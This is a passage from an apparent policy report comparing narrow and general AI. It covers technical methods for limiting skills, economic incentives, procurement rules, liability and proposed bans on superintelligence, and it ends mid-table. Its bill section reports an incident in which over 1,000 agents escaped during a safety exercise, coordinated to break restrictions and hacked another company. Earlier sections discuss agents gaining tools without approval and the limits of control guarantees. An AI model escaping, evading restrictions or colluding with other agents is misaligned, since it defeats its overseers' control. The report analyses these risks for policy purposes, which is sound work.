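Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects by training a model of 800 million weights with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. An operator can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 combinations from a single training run. Filtering would require a new run for each combination.

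The removal was incomplete. With half of the labels missing, the model was still as good at a removed subject as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% when filtering was used instead. Part of what remains is probably general skill with language, which helps with every subject. The researchers found that the separation improved in models of up to five billion weights, but they had not tested it in the largest models. They also warn that skills that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate by any method.

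Modules would let a company give hospitals a model with knowledge of virology and give everyone else a model without it, which could reduce misuse by customers. But the company would still own the complete model, so the concentration of power that Aguirre fears would remain.

### Copying one skill into a small model

In distillation, the developer runs the stronger model, or "teacher", on examples of the desired task and trains a new, smaller "student" to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible answer. These probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone. For example, if the teacher gives a blurred digit a high probability of being a 4 and a smaller probability of being a 9, the student learns that the two look similar.

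Michaud and colleagues compared pruning, distillation and training from scratch. On the first task, recognising handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy, pruned networks needed fewer examples than the others and could be smaller. Distillation and training from scratch could not reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons in the hidden layers. For Python, the pruned Llama also needed less additional data than a distilled model of the same size.

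The comparison favours pruning because a pruned model keeps much of what the original learned during pre-training, while a distilled model starts with nothing. Starting with nothing may be safer, though. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 study in which researchers suppressed a skill in a teacher model, then distilled that model into a new one. The new model performed like one trained only on harmless data. The distilled models in the study had at most 500 million weights, so the result may not apply to much larger models.

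Many products that companies describe as specialised models have been through neither process. Belova and colleagues report impressive results from two medical models, one of which beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the leading general models, on the hardest questions in a medical test. Developers made both by taking existing language models, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, and training them further on medical reasoning. This is good evidence that a fairly small model can become an expert, but adding medical skill does not remove the model's other skills.

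Pruning, unlearning and distillation also start with a general model, so somebody would still have to build one, as Meta did for PROMPTS.

Michaud and colleagues end with the open question of whether a general model is mostly a large collection of separate skills or gets its abilities from a single way of reasoning that it applies to everything. In the first case, engineers should eventually be able to extract one skill without the others. In the second, a narrow system as strong as the general one may be much harder to make.

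### Combining narrow systems into a general one

Even if engineers could make excellent narrow models, someone could combine them to do almost everything a general model does, as Drexler expected with his AI services. Belova and colleagues propose doing this deliberately, by building "societies" of small models that are each expert in one field, partly because large general models use so much energy and, in their view, reason poorly in fields without formal rules.

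To build each expert, developers would turn reliable texts into a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which drug treats which disease. Software would follow chains of these facts to create practice questions. A question might require the model to connect a symptom to a disease, the disease to a drug, and the drug to a side effect. Developers would then train the model further, rewarding it for following the correct chain as well as for reaching the right answer.

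A coordinating model would interpret the user's request, divide it into parts and send each part to a suitable expert model, so the user would not need to know which one to ask. For a question about a new medicine, it might use one model for biochemistry and another for law. The experts would exchange results, and the system would check the combined answer before returning it. Belova and colleagues say that adding more experts and improving the coordinator could bring such a society ever closer to the breadth of AGI. They consider this a reason not to build a single model that does everything.

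#### Whether the combination is as easy to test as its parts

The proposal's claim of easier validation is partly credible. Developers could test the biochemistry model against known results, replace it without retraining the others, and leave out an expert model in a dangerous subject. They could also record every message between the expert models, whereas the steps inside a single large network are difficult to interpret.

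But testing each expert separately can miss mistakes that arise only when experts are combined. A society of 100 experts contains 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and each could produce such mistakes. For example, the legal model's answer might apply to a drug for adults while the biochemistry model's answer applies to a dose for children. Errors can also accumulate. If an answer depends on five experts that are each right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 90% of the time.

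Belova and colleagues acknowledge that a loose collection of experts would not be reliable, and that its members might misunderstand one another or repeat work. They propose having the experts communicate through knowledge graphs, equations and formal proofs as well as ordinary language, and adding a final check. This should help when a question has a precise answer. But for a question such as whether a hospital should adopt a new treatment, the checker would need to understand medicine, law and cost together, which requires much of the breadth that the design was supposed to avoid. The medical results they report come from individual experts, so those results are not evidence that a whole society of experts would be reliable.

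#### Whether the combination is as safe as its parts

Michaud and colleagues hope that narrow tools could reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because a system needs many different skills to operate on its own in the world. A society of experts could supply those skills. A person would still decide what to do if the society only answered questions, but if its operator let it send emails, spend money and run programs, it would be a general agent made of narrow parts.

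The coordinator matters most to whether the system stays narrow. Belova and colleagues describe it in one place as a lightweight general-purpose model, so not every part of the system is narrow. A small coordinator may be less capable than a leading general model, but it controls which expert models are used and what requests they receive. A chemistry model and a purchasing model, each harmless alone, could together carry out a harmful plan.

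Combining narrow models would not necessarily protect jobs either. A group of them that matched a general model in every field would be just as useful to an employer who wanted to replace staff.

Stein argues that an agent's tools determine which actions it can take. An operator can therefore limit a general model by giving it few tools. But the model's range of actions can also grow quickly. The share of new tool packages that people wrote with help from AI rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents begin to write their own tools unaided, their range could grow without a person approving each addition.

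### What an outsider can verify

A regulator or customer may want to check a claim that a system is narrow. How well they can do so depends on what the developer has limited.

| What is narrow | What an outsider needs | What the check can show |
|---|---|---|
| The possible outputs | The model's design and the working software | That the system can return only certain kinds of answer |
| The tools and permissions | A full list of connections and records of their use | What the system can reach, if the list is complete |
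| The training data | The developer's data and training records | Which subjects the developer tried to exclude |
| The knowledge and skills | Tests, and preferably a copy of the weights | That a skill is present, but not that it is absent |
| The requests it accepts | Access as an ordinary user | How it usually responds, but not what the model could do |

Limits on outputs are the easiest to confirm. A classifier that can only choose among five crop diseases cannot write a computer program, whatever a user asks. A driverless car's controls are limited to steering, braking and a few other actions. Checking the limits on a chatbot's outputs has little value, because text can contain almost anything.

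It is much harder to prove that a model lacks knowledge. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the tester asked in the wrong way. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks on their own models set only a lower limit on how badly the models could behave, since someone else might find a better attack. Testers with access to the weights can check whether a little further training restores a skill, which gives stronger evidence than talking to the model. Training records also help, but a filter may have missed documents, and outsiders have to trust that the records are complete.

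Tools and permissions are easier to monitor than knowledge. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein used public listings to track tools that let agents make payments. Inspectors could use the same approach to detect when a supposedly narrow product gains access to a web browser or a bank account. They would also need the company's records, because public listings would miss private connections made for its own use. They would have to inspect the whole system, and repeat the inspection whenever the operator added a tool or another model.

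## Paying for narrow AI: research money, purchasing rules and taxes

Governments can encourage narrow AI without banning anything. They can fund research, set rules for what their own agencies buy, and change taxes so that narrow systems earn more or general ones cost more. Economists use the theory of directed technical change to explain when such incentives permanently change a technology's course and when the effect lasts only as long as the incentives.

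### How a temporary subsidy can redirect research

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied the theory to clean and polluting energy. In their model, scientists decide in each period which of two technologies to improve, and they choose the one that promises more profit. With narrow AI (n) in the place of clean energy and general AI (g) in the place of polluting energy, the relative profit is:

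**Πn/Πg = (ηn/ηg) × (pn/pg)^(1/(1−α)) × (Ln/Lg) × (An/Ag)**

Π is the profit a researcher can expect from working on a technology, and η is the chance that the research succeeds. p is the price of what the technology produces, L is the number of workers using it, and A is its average quality at the end of the previous period. α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on machines. If the whole expression is greater than 1, researchers work on narrow AI.

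Price favours the less advanced technology, because its output is scarcer and sells for more. Market size usually favours the more advanced one, since an improvement earns more when more people use the technology. Accumulated knowledge usually does too, because researchers build on what already exists.

The balance depends on how readily buyers switch between the two technologies' outputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is roughly the percentage change in relative purchases when relative prices change by 1%. If ε is above 1, the technologies are substitutes, and market size and knowledge together outweigh price, so researchers keep improving whichever technology is ahead.

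Suppose that α is one-third, ε is 4 and research is equally likely to succeed in either field. If all researchers work on one technology, its quality rises by 10% per period. General AI starts at 100 and narrow AI at 80. A researcher who thinks everyone else will work on general AI expects it to reach 110 and narrow AI to stay at 80. The price term is then 110/80, or 1.375, the market-size term is (80/110)², or 0.53, and the knowledge term is 80/100, or 0.8. Their product is 0.58, so narrow research earns 58% as much as general research and nobody chooses it.

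A subsidy of just over 72% on the profits from narrow research would reverse this. While the subsidy lasted, narrow AI would improve and general AI would not.

| | Narrow quality | General quality | Narrow profit relative to general, before subsidy | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 100 | 0.58 | 72% |
| After 1 period | 88 | 100 | 0.70 | 42% |
| After 2 periods | 96.8 | 100 | 0.85 | 17% |
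| After 3 periods | 106.5 | 100 | 1.03 | None |

After three periods the government can stop paying, because by then narrow research is more profitable even for someone who expects everyone else to return to general AI. A tax of about 42% on profits from general research would have had the same effect.

Because researchers spend those three periods on the weaker technology, the economy's output at the end is about 6% lower than it would have been without the subsidy. Waiting makes redirection harder. If the government acted five periods later, it would need a subsidy of about 346% for eight periods.

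The result also depends on ε. If it is above 1 but below 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in this example, a temporary subsidy still moves the researchers, but production with the other technology keeps growing. If ε is below 1, the technologies are complements, so people need both. Researchers then tend to improve whichever is behind, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on what they work on.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

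Narrow and general systems are close substitutes for some jobs and complements for others. A company can sort its invoices with either, but a weather service cannot replace its forecasting model with a chatbot, and a biologist whose general agent runs AlphaFold uses both. The economic model's result therefore depends on the job. A temporary subsidy has the best chance of tipping research toward narrow tools in jobs like sorting invoices, but general models are quickly becoming cheaper for these jobs, so the gap that a subsidy has to close may be growing.

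A more serious difficulty is that progress in general AI also improves narrow AI. In the energy model, better fossil-fuel technology does not directly produce better renewable technology. But AI developers often use general models to build narrow ones, for example through distillation, so narrow AI might slow down if researchers abandoned general models. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for some borrowing of this kind. Their conclusions hold if the favoured technology, once it is far enough ahead, can keep improving mainly from its own stock of knowledge. Weather models, which learn from measurements, might meet this condition, but PROMPTS, the Kenyan health service built on Meta's Llama, probably would not.

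Knowledge can also flow from narrow AI to general AI. Developers of general AI might copy enough from narrow research to gain 5% for every 10% that narrow AI gains. In the example above, narrow AI would then need six periods instead of three to build the lead of about 5% that makes it self-supporting. If they could copy everything, narrow AI would never catch up.

Narrow AI is also many separate technologies. A better cough-screening model does little for a tax office, whereas an improvement to a foundation model can help thousands of products. A government might therefore have to steer research separately in crop diagnosis, medical imaging and many other fields. Some work would apply across fields, such as better methods for testing models or training them on few examples.

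Because of these differences, a short subsidy is unlikely to permanently change the direction of AI in general. It could still do so in particular fields that have their own data, and a subsidy can pay for useful systems even if it doesn't cause a lasting change of direction.

### The argument for redirecting AI

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who helped create the energy model, has long argued that AI research is heading in the wrong direction. According to MIT Sloan's *The AI road not taken*, he thinks it focuses too much on automating work and too little on making people more productive. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call for AI that makes human skills more valuable.

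One of the three tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance guides an untrained person through every step, so the airline no longer needs skilled mechanics. Another helps a trained mechanic choose tests, interpret the results and practise on realistic cases. The same general model could power both, and the economists describe pro-worker AI as a different way of using technology rather than a separate kind of technology. One of their real examples is much narrower. A Chinese delivery platform added a tool that converts between speech and text so that couriers with impaired hearing could phone customers. These couriers had received worse customer ratings than others, and the tool closed the gap.

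Such tools should make money for employers, so the economists have to explain why the market would neglect them. One reason they give is that a company can profit from automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a firm pays someone $60 an hour who could earn only $40 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $50. The firm saves $10 an hour by using the machine, but the economy loses $10 an hour because it spends $50 to free up labour worth $40. They also argue that the leading AI companies have built their businesses around automation, that start-ups design products those companies might buy, and that many AI researchers treat AGI as the field's highest goal.

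Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, put more emphasis on power. They object to three features of the leading laboratories' programme: competing with people at human tasks, making machines autonomous, and concentrating money and decisions in a small group. They report that Microsoft invested $1 billion in a single year in OpenAI's development of the language model GPT-3, a project with a staff of about 150. That is almost $7 million per person, roughly the ratio of investment to staff at the Soviet Union's state planning agency in 1975.

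*How AI Fails Us* also revives the appropriate technology movement's complaint about labour-saving machinery. Most people outside the industrialised world live by their labour, and the paper calls AI that automates work "the inappropriate technology par excellence" for them. It proposes funding many approaches at once, including systems, such as AlphaFold, for tasks that people do badly.

The essay's best historical evidence comes from computing. In the 1960s the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider ran a research office in the US Defense Department and paid for work on computers that would help people think and communicate. One project grew into the internet, and another was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated windows and the mouse in 1968 and inspired much of the later work on personal computers. Public funding for a neglected direction thus changed the industry. But personal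 computers and the internet are among the most general tools ever made, so they support the case for technology that assists people and spreads control, while offering little support for making it narrow.

The essay appeared a year before ChatGPT. It predicted that the focus on automation would bring rapidly diminishing returns, but general models have since become far more capable and brought in enormous revenue. Its warning about concentration has held up better, because only a few companies can afford to train the leading models.

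### Objections to steering with public money

The economist Joshua Gans thinks nobody can identify pro-worker technology reliably enough to promote it. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he points out that skills command high pay partly because they are scarce, so a tool that lets more people do skilled work can lower the pay of those who could do it already. Universal education lowered the pay of people who could already read, but nobody calls education bad for workers. He wants economists to first name the cost or benefit that the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and then choose a policy that corrects it. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy*, a 2026 post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that millions of business decisions shape a technology's effect on jobs.

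Gans is a little unfair to the proposal, which does describe market failures, including the one in the $60 example. His demand is still a useful test for narrow AI, and the result depends on the aim. The market failure is easy to see when a tool would help people too poor to pay for it. The price of a system that might escape human control leaves out the danger to everyone else, but nobody knows how large that danger is, so nobody can calculate the right subsidy for safer alternatives. For jobs, the market failure may be real, but narrow AI is a poor remedy because a narrow system can replace a worker as easily as a general one can.

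Governments may also back the wrong projects, as the United States and West Germany did with giant wind turbines. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest competitive prizes, which pay for results rather than for a design the government chose in advance. They point to China, which subsidises many competing companies and lets most of them fail, but doubt that American politics would tolerate so many publicly funded failures. *How AI Fails Us* has a similar problem, because if central planners cannot judge which technology society needs, a ministry promoting narrow AI could make the same mistake as a laboratory that bets everything on AGI. Spreading grants among many independent projects reduces this danger but makes a coordinated change of direction less likely.

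General AI may be worth more than narrow AI. In Sytsma's model, an economy with general agents grew much faster than one with tools that only assist people, though he assumed the agents were safe. Even a good narrow system can be a poor investment if something better arrives soon. A system that costs $500,000 and saves $150,000 a year pays for itself in a little over three years. If a general model makes it obsolete after two, the buyer loses $200,000. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AGI distant, but concede that companies expecting it within a few years have little reason to invest in anything else. Public funders face the same uncertainty, which favours projects that pay back quickly or produce something lasting, such as a good dataset.

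### Research money and public supply

The case for public money is strongest where narrow AI would be useful but unprofitable. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three examples: tools for poor people, models for languages with little digital text, and software for jobs only governments do, such as sending a citizen's request to the right office.

A crop-disease app might cost $500,000 to build and $100,000 a year to run. If it raised the incomes of 200,000 farmers by $5 a year each, the total gain would be $1 million a year. But if each farmer could pay only 50 cents a year, revenue would just cover the running costs, and a company would never recover the cost of building it. If a government paid for the app, farmers would gain twice the building cost every year, before subtracting running costs.

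Languages are a harder case for supporters of narrow AI. Large language models score about 45 percentage points lower on tests of understanding, mathematics and general knowledge in 16 African languages than in English and French. ChatGPT recognises only 10–20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. Public money could greatly improve these results, but usually by producing a better general model.

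The same is true of some computing grants. India's national AI mission gave a domestic developer the chips to train a local-language model. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, using 1,000 chips for 90 days is worth about $4.3 million, which is a large subsidy for anyone training a language model. It would be worth much less to the developers of a crop-disease classifier like Nuru, whose cassava model needed only 2,756 images. They need people who can photograph sick plants and diagnose them correctly. A government that wants more narrow AI should therefore put more of its money into collecting data and testing systems.

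Such spending has already helped produce AI tools for science, since AlphaFold and the AI weather models both depend on measurements that researchers collected over many years. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a public body, already runs one of the weather models. Forecasts and protein structures are good candidates for public supply because they have many users who would each pay little or nothing. A funder would have to screen biological models for the risk of misuse before releasing them.

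Government research funding for AI is small compared with private investment but large compared with the cost of most narrow systems. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is "surely enough money to move the needle". That is about 3% of the combined annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by August 2026. It would pay for 6,000 narrow systems a year at $500,000 each. Staff may be scarcer than money, because industry hired nearly 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

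Public support for small AI can be a step toward large models rather than a lasting alternative to them. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) recommends that countries adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions and, over time, work toward developing frontier AI themselves. Countries that follow this path would use small AI temporarily, as some farmers used treadle pumps before buying engines.

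### What governments buy

Governments can influence AI more through purchasing than through research grants. American public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion for health care in 2023, 43% of the national total. Spending 1% of that on AI would come to $21 billion, seven times what the federal government has been spending on AI research. Public money also covers 92% of spending on American schools.

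In 2009 about a tenth of American hospitals had electronic health records. Congress offered hospitals money to adopt them and set penalties for those that did not, and within a decade almost all had them. A large payer can thus spread a technology quickly, though not necessarily the best version of it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that public insurers could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools, which would create a market for tools that extend nurses' skills.

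Purchasing also addresses a weakness of the appropriate technology movement, which produced many designs but did little to create demand for them. The criteria buyers choose then determine what companies build. The World Bank recommends rewarding tools that work offline and keep data in the country, instead of those that rank highest in model comparisons. For example, a health ministry could compare bids on accuracy alone, or it could give accuracy 70% of the marks and offline use and keeping data in the country 15% each.

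| Bid | Accuracy | Works offline and keeps data in the country | Score on accuracy alone | Score with all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model in a foreign data centre | 92 | No | 92 | 64.4 |
| Small general model on a phone | 88 | Yes | 88 | 91.6 |
| Narrow model on a phone | 86 | Yes | 86 | 90.2 |

Under the new criteria, the contract goes to a small model instead of the large one, but the small model is still general. A ministry that only wants a reliable service in remote clinics should be content with that. If it wants a narrow system because narrow systems are easier to test, it has to ask for one explicitly.

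#### A rule that puts narrow tools first

Relins and Birks propose such a rule for policing and other public services. An agency would first ask whether a narrow tool could solve its problem and whether it had the data, methods and expertise to build one. If so, it should prefer that tool. Otherwise, it could consider a general system but would have to record why no narrower tool would work. They also want police forces to pause operational use of general AI until researchers know how to evaluate it in policing.

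The rule classifies a product by the model inside it. A form-filling program that runs on a general language model counts as general AI, however limited it looks. Otherwise, a supplier could put a simple interface on a chatbot and call it narrow. A longer process also counts as general AI even if a general model performs only one step, such as summarising a statement before a narrow classifier scores it, because a mistake in the summary affects the score. It is less clear how the rule would treat a small classifier that was trained on examples labelled by a general model but runs without it.

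Relins and Birks accept that a narrow tool will often be unworkable because the data do not exist or development costs too much. Agencies could reduce the cost problem by buying together. In the earlier cost example, a narrow system broke even against a general one at 60 million uses. An agency with 2 million uses a year would take 30 years to reach that number, but 40 such agencies sharing one system would reach it in nine months.

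The rule costs little to adopt and makes officials consider an option they might otherwise ignore. Its weakness is that the agency judges its own compliance. An official who wants a chatbot can write that no narrow tool was practical, and unless an outside auditor checks these explanations, they may become a formality. A public list of narrow tools that had passed independent tests would make a false explanation harder to defend. Denmark similarly limited its wind power subsidy to turbines that its test station had approved.

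### Taxes on labour, software and general AI

The United States taxes employing people much more heavily than buying software to replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues want the two taxed at the same rate. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year before tax and software that does the same job costs $52,000. With a 25% tax on labour and 5% on software, the worker costs $62,500 and the software $54,600, so the firm automates even though the worker is cheaper before tax. If both taxes were 15%, the worker would cost $57,500 and the software $59,800, and the firm would keep the worker.

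This reform would remove a distortion whether or not anyone wanted to steer AI. But it doesn't distinguish narrow software from general software. A narrow program that replaces a clerk would lose the same advantage as a general agent that replaces one, and a general model that helps the clerk would gain no advantage over a narrow model that does the same.

Favouring narrow AI would require a tax on general systems or a subsidy for narrow ones. Either would change how many uses a narrow system needs to pay for itself. In the earlier example, once the price of general AI had fallen to 0.3 cents per use, a narrow system cost $480,000 more to set up and saved 0.1 cents per use.

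| Policy | Extra cost of setting up the narrow system | Saving per use | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $480,000 | 0.1 cents | 480 million |
| Tax of 0.2 cents per use on general AI | $480,000 | 0.3 cents | 160 million |
| Grant of $400,000 for the narrow system | $80,000 | 0.1 cents | 80 million |
| Both | $80,000 | 0.3 cents | About 27 million |

The grant costs the public $400,000 for each system it supports, and it can go to a chosen field. The tax raises money, but it falls on users who have no narrow alternative, such as a small shop that uses a chatbot for a few unrelated questions. A tax on profits, which is as effective as a subsidy in the energy model, would have little immediate effect on an AI company that spends everything it earns on computing power.

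The energy model suggests using separate policies for separate problems. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the best policy combined a tax on pollution with support for clean research, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would reduce production more than necessary. By the same reasoning, a government could tax a harm that general AI already causes, if it could measure the harm, and use grants to influence what researchers build next. Making companies pay for the damage their systems do could have a similar effect to the tax.

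A tax on general AI would also need a legal definition of it. Companies would have an incentive to relabel their products or divide a general system into parts that each looked narrow. A tax authority would have to apply the same definition to every company, whereas a grant programme can leave a doubtful case such as AlphaFold to a panel of experts, and a mistake affects only one grant.

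## Forbidding general AI while allowing narrow tools

Taxes and grants leave companies free to build any AI they can afford. People who fear that one uncontrollable system could cause a disaster want the law to forbid the most powerful systems. A ban needs a definition even more than a tax does, because a mistake in the definition could send a researcher to prison or leave a dangerous system legal. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 plan and a 2026 bill in the US Congress define the forbidden systems differently and would leave different tools on the market.

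### Aguirre's triple intersection

Aguirre bases his proposal on the autonomy, generality and intelligence (how well a system performs) of AI systems. He draws these properties as overlapping circles, with AGI where all three meet, and he wants to keep companies out of this "triple intersection". In *Keep the Future Human*, he considers systems with only one of the properties the least troubling. A bot that bids in auctions, for example, acts by itself but is neither general nor very capable. His suggested rules get stricter with each added property.

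| Strong properties | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spam filter | No special rules |
| One | AlphaGo, which plays one board game | Rules that depend on the use |
| Two | Driverless car, or a capable chatbot that only advises | Registration before training, then evidence of safety and outside audits before release |
| Three | General agent that performs as well as experts | Official approval before training, then a guarantee of control before release |

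Nobody can yet give the guarantee that the last row requires, so for now the requirement amounts to a ban. When Aguirre wrote, he could say that people made the important decisions in most AI systems. Users have since connected general models to web browsers, files and bank accounts, which has moved many products closer to the last row.

Generality and intelligence are hard to measure, so Aguirre adds a limit on something easier to count. No developer could use more than 10^27 operations to train a model, or more than 10^20 operations per second to run one. Engineers estimate the training figure for a language model with a simple formula:

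**operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens**

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Aguirre's limit is about 110 times higher. Few narrow systems would come close to that limit, which would cost about $1.4 billion to reach if a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

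Developers keep learning to get more capability from less computing, as they did when they made smaller models that matched the first ChatGPT. A fixed limit on training computing would therefore allow more capable systems every year, and regulators would have to keep lowering it. Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large one's outputs, could also get around the limit because the small model needs little training of its own. If the law counted the large model's computing as well, it would also restrict many narrow systems that developers make by distillation.

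Aguirre expects the limit to steer the industry as well as restrain it, because companies that could no longer make models bigger would spend the money on making smaller systems more varied and specialised. Some probably would, but he would also allow general systems at about human level if they lacked autonomy, and companies might prefer to compete over those. Investors attracted by the prospect of AGI might also take their money out of AI.

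### Making developers pay for harm

Aguirre also proposes changing liability, the legal duty to pay for damage. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person usually has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody can explain why a neural network acted as it did. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems in the triple intersection, so that the developer would pay however careful it had been. Liability would also be "joint and several", which lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Developers whose systems clearly lacked one of the three properties would face milder rules.

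This could make a narrower product more profitable without a subsidy. Suppose a general agent earns $300 million a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing $50 billion in damage, while a narrower version earns $200 million and has a 0.1% chance of causing the same damage.

| | General agent | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before damages | $300 million | $200 million |
| Average damage per year | $500 million | $50 million |
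| Profit if victims recover a fifth of the damage | $200 million | $190 million |
| Profit if victims recover all of it | Loss of $200 million | $150 million |

If negligence claims recover only a fifth of the damage, the company does slightly better with the general agent. Under strict liability, it would choose the narrower version. The company also knows its product better than a regulator does, so the law can let it find the cheapest way to reduce the danger.

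Liability works less well for the disasters that worry Aguirre most. If a company with $50 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the average harm is $10 billion a year. Since the company can't pay more than it owns, its average loss is only $500 million, or 5% of the harm. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe that destroyed the economy. This is a good reason to combine liability with a limit on computing, as Aguirre does.

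### Tools that people can control

Max Tegmark, a physicist who worked on the switch-puzzle experiments, defines tool AI by whether people can control it. A driverless car acts by itself, but it can count as a tool if its makers can very reliably guarantee that people will remain in control. Karnofsky's tool, by contrast, only gives advice. Tegmark's definition allows a general system to be a tool, so a policy based on it would not necessarily favour narrow AI.

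The definition requires tool AI to be controllable, so the argument moves to what counts as a guarantee. Aguirre wants an estimated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. Testing is one way to get such a number. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that it fails less than once in a million tasks, they would need about three million successes in a row. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is far easier to arrange for a car on mapped streets than for an agent that can take on almost any job.

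Mathematical proof could give a stronger guarantee. Engineers would write a program so that they could prove, for example, that a person can always shut it down. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that such proofs are possible today only for fairly short programs and simple properties, though Aguirre hopes AI will help extend them. Engineers might first prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as the part that controls which actions the model may take.

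A controllable system can still do great harm if the person controlling it is malicious. Aguirre gives the example of someone who wants a new chemical weapon. Today that person would have to find and pay a team of chemists willing to help, but a capable, obedient AI could take their place. He also expects AI tools to make fraud, impersonation and manipulation easier. Users who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so he would restrict the public release of powerful models.

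That would make small AI harder to build. Jacaranda, for example, could not have adapted Llama if Meta had kept the weights private. A restriction on only the most powerful models might spare such projects, but they would fall further behind what large companies could offer. Aguirre recognises the conflict between safety and spreading power. As a partial solution, he suggests public or non-profit developers, along with AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

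### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in the US Congress on 23 September. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justified the bill partly by an incident that became public in July. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers for their assignment.

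The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first defined the term in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published with the announcement. Their definition includes any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding people's across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The introduced text sets a higher bar for breadth. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system has to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

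Without the phrase about easy modification, a company could sell a model just below the line and leave customers to add the missing abilities with some fine-tuning or a few connected tools. But the summary did not say how much work counts as easy. A regulator might set the limit at 1% of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that much computing would cost only about $140,000 at the chip prices assumed above. A model with a dangerous module switched off would clearly be easy to modify, because its operator could switch the module back on. A model that had never learned the dangerous subject would be harder to class as easy to modify, although nobody could prove that there was no easy way to teach it.

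#### Precursor traits

The introduced bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also names helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying one's own functions. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, whether in a company's products or for its internal use.

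#### The pause and the penalties

A separate rule would immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's limit, and training a system at that level would cost about $14 million in chip rental under the same assumptions. The pause has no fixed end date and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules, which could take years. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release.

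A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. *Reason* objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A researcher might therefore commit a crime by ignoring a serious risk that a new model would have a forbidden trait, even without wanting to build such a model. The sponsors compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a physicist is very unlikely to build a bomb by accident, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

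#### Prospects in Congress

The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

Casar has suggested a shorter bill for the next Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this term as AI research that needs no human intervention. It finds that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A ban that adopted this definition would therefore forbid something that does not yet exist, while the current bill's wording probably covers systems already in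 use.

Campaigners want similar laws elsewhere. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the group ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries, and a British politician has argued that superintelligence developed in the UK would threaten national security.

### Which systems the bill would catch

The sponsors' summary contains no exemption for narrow systems. Most would not need one, because they do not outperform people in most domains and use too little computing power to fall under the pause. But the precursor rule does not require a system to have broad abilities, so it could apply to a system with a single skill.

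| System | Beats people in most domains? | Has a precursor trait? | Falls under the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuru | No | No | No |
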